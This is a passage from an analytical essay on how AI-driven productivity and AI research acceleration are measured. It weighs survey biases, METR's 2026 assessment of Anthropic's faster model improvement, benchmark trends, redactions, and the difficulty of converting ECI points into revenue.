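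The researchers recruited these scientists through online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented, and two of the three institutions belong to a company that sells AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, has a similar problem. In its survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but all of them were on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, which few sceptics would join. The study's record of what scientists did is more informative. They followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or changes. If that share fell for the same kinds of request after a new model came out, it would be some evidence that the answers had improved.

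### Better ways to ask

The simplest improvement would be to survey the same people repeatedly, which METR wants to do. In March 2027, METR could compare the forecast of 2.5 with what the same people report then. This would also prevent changes in who answers from shifting the average. Suppose founders report an uplift of 3 and academics report 1.5, so a survey with equal numbers of each averages 2.25. If founders make up 70% of the next survey, the average rises to 2.55, even though neither group's answers have changed.

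Researchers could also hide which model people are using. Anthropic tests its models on problems that its engineers once solved, giving each model the code, logs and messages as they stood at the time. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than the earlier Opus 5, but Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The company suggested that the score was misleading because Mythos 5.1 tended to stop investigating sooner. That may be right, but the staff knew they were using the newer model and may have expected it to be better. Anthropic could randomly assign each programmer one of the two models for a few weeks, without naming it, and ask them to rate it. Some would recognise a model by its style, so researchers should also ask them to guess which one they had.

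METR recommends surveying managers, or people who study productivity, because they are closer to deciding what AI tools are worth paying for. A manager sees what a whole team delivers and is less likely to mistake enjoyable work for productive work. But managers who approved a large AI budget have a reason to defend it. Redwood Research's essay favors surveying employees who understand exactly what the question means, even if they are not a representative sample. A company could ask both groups about the same team and look into any large disagreement.

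The strongest test would be to take AI away from some respondents for a month. METR suggests doing this so that the question about pay has real consequences. In the standard method economists use, each person names the smallest payment they would accept for a month without AI, and the researchers then draw a sum at random. If the sum is at least as large as the person's figure, the person receives it and loses access. Someone who would accept $1,000 gains nothing by asking for $3,000, and would miss out if the sum drawn were $2,000. METR would also put the question to employers.

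Such a study would struggle to recruit participants, as METR's second trial did, and it would measure dependence as well as benefit. Karpathy, for example, says he is slowly losing the ability to write code by hand, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*.

### Whether a constant bias leaves the trend usable

If people always overestimate AI's benefit by the same factor, the growth in their answers is still correct. Developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them about 1.5 times as fast as it really had. Applying that factor to the survey answers lowers both years equally, but other kinds of error change the growth rate:

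| Assumed error | March 2025 | March 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.3 | 2.0 | 54% |
| Answers 1.5 times too high in both years | 0.87 | 1.33 | 54% |
| Answers 0.5 too high in both years | 0.8 | 1.5 | 88% |
| Answers 1.2 times too high, then 1.5 times | 1.08 | 1.33 | 23% |

The trend is the same in the second row, but the conclusion about 2025 changes, because AI would have made these people less productive that year. A trend with a constant bias therefore doesn't help us decide whether AI was worth paying for.

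The bias is likely to change over time. As agents improve, people take on more Cadillac tasks, which inflates their estimates of speedup more each year. They also forget how long work took by hand. Publicity about studies like METR's could lower the estimates. Cadillac tasks distort answers about value less, so the trend in value is more reliable than the trend in speed.

A change in bias is unlikely to explain the entire rise. If true value uplift had stayed flat, people who overestimated it by a factor of 1.5 in March 2025 would have had to overestimate it by a factor of 2.3 a year later. The survey is reasonable evidence that AI became more useful to these workers, but weak evidence of how quickly. Anthropic's series, which rises from 1.5 to 4, is harder to use even as evidence that AI became more useful, because the number of respondents and the averaging method changed between surveys,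 and there is little reason to think the bias stayed the same.

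## Studies that combine several measures

Combining measures helps if their errors have different causes. For example, people who overestimate how much AI helps them can distort a survey's results, but not a model's benchmark score. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI.

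### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

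The scores included models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could put these on the same timeline as the public models by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

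### The benchmark estimate

Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is equivalent to making about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices in the analysis, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. These results illustrate Lewis's objection to capability scales.

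The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure could be the misleading one.

METR's time horizons are a partial check on whether Anthropic's pace doubled. The logarithm of the time horizon formerly tracked the ECI closely, so if the pace had doubled, the doubling time of Anthropic's horizons should have halved. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months, compared with about four months on METR's earlier chart, which is a much smaller change than halving. But they tested only public models, and a trend fitted over several years would make a recent acceleration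 at one company harder to see.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR used the other evidence mainly to find the cause. Larger training runs normally produce better models, but Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR could "confidently" rule out faster growth in training computation. This is the strongest causal finding because Anthropic keeps exact records of the computation it uses.

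Hiring is harder to dismiss, and one researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. But Anthropic was already hiring before October 2025, so hiring could explain faster progress only if the research staff had started to grow faster or the new hires were unusually good.

The interviews also suggested how AI might be speeding up research. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Researchers also described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon make major contributions to model training on its own, which it could not yet do. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

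The weakest evidence came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and had noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no in its summary.

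METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the contributions are additive and Anthropic's pace of progress doubled, AI would have added 0.8 times the old pace, and Anthropic would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. If the pace had risen only to 1.4 times the old pace, AI would have added about 0.3 times the old pace.

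Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, calculated how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose algorithms used to provide two thirds of it. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast:

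(2/3 × 2.5) + (1/3 × 1) = 2

Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, finding algorithms 2.5 times faster requires labour to speed up by the square of 2.5, or about 6 times. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, which rises to about 10 because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

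Cotra is surprised by how closely this matches the 12 from the Slack polls. The match is weak confirmation, because other reasonable assumptions could have halved or doubled the calculated figure. Cadillac tasks may also have inflated the staff's answers.

### A jump and a steeper slope

Part of what METR describes as a faster rate of improvement may have been a one-time jump. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, assuming that Anthropic's scores jumped when it introduced Mythos, a larger kind of model than Opus. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the data quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the new model, raised the figure to 1.69.

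The difference matters for forecasts. Suppose a score used to rise by 15 points a year and has just risen by 29, which is roughly what happened to the AECI:

| Explanation | Gain in the past year | Gain next year at the same slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steeper slope only | 29 | 29 |
| Jump of 5, then a slope of 24 a year | 29 | 24 |
| Jump of 14, with the old slope of 15 a year | 29 | 15 |

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could support the last row, but the newer unreleased models make it hard to defend. Several of the unreleased models' scores come from after the supposed jump, and they kept rising faster than the old trend. Someone who followed only public releases could reasonably have concluded that the pace had not changed.

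The replotting is less reliable than METR's analysis because dprkay tried several versions after seeing the data and left some models out of some of them. The two analyses also don't disagree by much. dprkay thinks Anthropic is probably progressing about twice as fast now, but that it was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026. dprkay also acknowledges that the whole pattern could be noise.

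### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say it had seen key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but it could not say what they showed.

Readers can therefore examine the AECI trend, as dprkay did, but they can't check why METR gives AI most of the credit or find out what all the competing explanations are. In one interview excerpt that dprkay quotes, the researcher's favoured explanation appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

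Anthropic told METR that the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, because a rival would learn a lot from knowing which kinds of research were working. But the redactions would also hide a weak argument, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

METR disclosed several facts relevant to how much to trust it. Its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

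Anthropic's public risk report in August described the effect of AI on the pace of its research as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one indicator implied 1.97. How close the figure is to 2 matters because an AI-driven doubling is a danger threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

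### Six measures from late 2025 to spring 2026

Few people will get access like METR's, but anyone can compare public measures over the same period. The months around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 are a good period for this comparison, because many programmers say coding agents became much better then.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Average growth per month | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
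| Best Claude Opus time horizon | 5 hours (November 2025) | 12 hours (February 2026) | 43% | Cotra |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate | $30 billion (start of 2026) | $55 billion (end of March) | 22% | You and Bye |
| Google's monthly tokens | 1.3 quadrillion (October 2025) | 3.2 quadrillion (May 2026) | 14% | Google |
| Claude Code's share of public commits | 0.7% (September 2025) | 4.5% (March 2026) | 42% | AI Focus |
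| Developers in METR's trial who held back tasks | no figure | 30–50% (trial begun in August 2025) | unknown | METR |
| Self-reported value uplift | 1.3 (March 2025, recalled) | 2.0 (March 2026) | 4% | METR |

Trial participation may have changed before the other measures did. METR began recruiting for its second trial months before Opus 4.5 came out, and some developers were unwilling to work without AI. But METR had also cut the pay by two thirds, which may have reduced participation too, and it did not report when the refusals began.

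Self-reports were also high before most of the rise in revenue and commits. On LessWrong, wunan discussed a post about the Opus 4.5 system card, according to which Anthropic's heaviest users reported a median uplift of 2. But people had also reported gains in early 2025, when METR found that AI was slowing them down, so an early rise in self-reports is not a reliable signal.

The other changes came in the order one would expect if better models attracted customers. Opus 4.5 came out in November, programmers talked about a leap in December, revenue surged in the first quarter, and Claude Code's share of commits was far higher by mid-March. The dates don't prove that the models caused the later changes, because Claude Code's revenue was already growing very fast by September 2025. The order also depends on when people took the measurements. METR asked about March of each year in its survey,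 so it could not have detected a change in December.

Part of the acceleration in revenue comes from adding together two companies that grow at different rates. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth speeds up even if neither company grows faster. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's run rate was about $21 billion and Anthropic's $9 billion. At 3.5-fold and 10-fold growth, their combined revenue would grow about 5.5-fold in a year, up from 4.7-fold in 2025. It actually grew at an annual rate of 7.5-fold up to August, so this effect explains less than a third of the acceleration.

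### Agreement with a common cause

All six measures suggest that something changed, but they are not independent, because most of them draw heavily on programming. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, and METR's trial and the commit counts cover only programming. Coding agents probably drove much of the growth in revenue, and many of the people who reported their own uplift write code for a living. Only Google's token total is mainly about something else, and it rises whenever Google adds AI to another product.

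A simultaneous rise in several measures is weaker evidence of progress if the measures share a cause. If each of five measures has a 20% chance of rising sharply in some half-year even when models haven't improved, and their causes are independent, the chance that all five rise is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five follow the popularity of one coding agent, the chance is 1 in 5. The real chance is between these, because Claude Code's popularity could raise its revenue and its share of commits but could not lengthen the time horizons METR measures.

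Gains on different benchmarks also share causes. According to Epoch AI, growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Both changes came roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Two benchmarks of easily checked tasks can therefore confirm faster progress on such tasks, but not in AI generally.

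A measure that the shared cause can't affect would provide better confirmation. For instance, a sharp rise in AI's success at freelance design projects would be hard to attribute to coding agents. Measures that don't change are useful too. Hua found that five model upgrades brought no reliable rise in merged work, which suggests that in the 2026 surge, agents' capabilities and companies' spending on them grew more than the output of finished software.

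### What a point of ECI is worth

An analyst who knew how the measures were related could convert one into another. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) expresses the hope that an extra point on the best ECI score translates into revenue. This would give the ECI a practical meaning and make it easier to say what an acceleration in the score amounts to.

A crude conversion is easy to calculate. Since September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025. If every point multiplies revenue by the same amount, that amount is:

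4.7^(1/14) = 1.12

Each ECI point would thus be worth 12% more revenue. The ECI score rose 20 points in a year, from 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 a year later. With revenue growing at the 7.5-fold annual rate of 2026, each point would be worth 11%. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, it would be worth 15%.

The similarity of 11% and 12% means little, because the same arithmetic would give a conversion rate between ECI points and anything else that grew in those years. Individual releases are a harder test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about five points above its predecessor. At 12% per point, OpenAI's revenue should have risen by about 76%, but it was flat.

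A proper estimate would need monthly spending on each model, its price, and the scores of both the model and its rivals. An economist could then fit an equation like this one:

ln(spending on a model) = a + b × (its ECI) + c × (best rival's ECI) + d × ln(price)

Here b reflects how much a model gains from a one-point improvement when its rivals don't improve, and c, which should be negative, reflects how much it loses when its best rival gains a point. When every model improves by a point, the industry gains only b + c. If b were 0.12 and c were −0.12, a ten-point improvement by every company would leave total spending unchanged, even though each company's revenue would have risen whenever it pulled ahead. The equation would also need to account for customers who would have arrived even without better models, and for shortages of computing power, which limit what a company can sell.

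AI companies don't publish spending by model, though data from routing services could substitute for part of it. The June 2026 order that cut off access to Fable 5 for two and a half weeks could also help, because it lowered the best score among the models available to Anthropic's customers without any decision by Anthropic. The company could compare its usage-based revenue before, during and after the cutoff. Subscription revenue would be less informative, since few people cancel within three weeks.

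The answer may also depend on why the ECI rose. Epoch AI offers two explanations for the strong correlation between scores on different benchmarks. Models may have some general ability, or companies may work on many fields separately before each release. In the second case, a point gained from better coding could bring in far more money than a point gained from better chess, so there would be no single conversion rate between ECI points and revenue.

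### The trouble with a single index

An average of all the measures would be a poor index of AI progress. The five growth rates in the table average 25% a month, but most of them are not close to that figure. Replacing Claude Code's share of commits with merged work per developer, which barely changed, would lower the average to about 17%. Most of the measures also concern programming, so an equal-weighted index would mainly track coding agents.

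Averaging works better within the ECI than across different kinds of measures because benchmark scores are strongly correlated, and much of the difference between them is error that partly cancels out. Revenue and benchmark scores differ for reasons people want to know about. For GPT-6.2 Astra, an index of all three measures would combine a top ECI score with flat results on Epoch's own work and flat revenue. It would show modest progress and hide the disagreement between the benchmarks and the other two measures.

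Two measures of the same activity can also be more informative when reported separately. Anthropic reports that the proportion of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, while Claude Code's share of commits rose about 7-fold in under six months. The periods and agents differ, but the gap suggests that much of the growth in Claude Code's share came from heavier use within projects or from programmers switching to it, and less from projects using agents for the first time.

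METR also published its results separately instead of averaging them: 1.9 for the AECI, 1.4 with other companies' models included, and 12 for the staff polls, which used emoji votes. It disclosed that its team was not unanimous. A reader who distrusts the polls can ignore the 12 and still use the other two figures.
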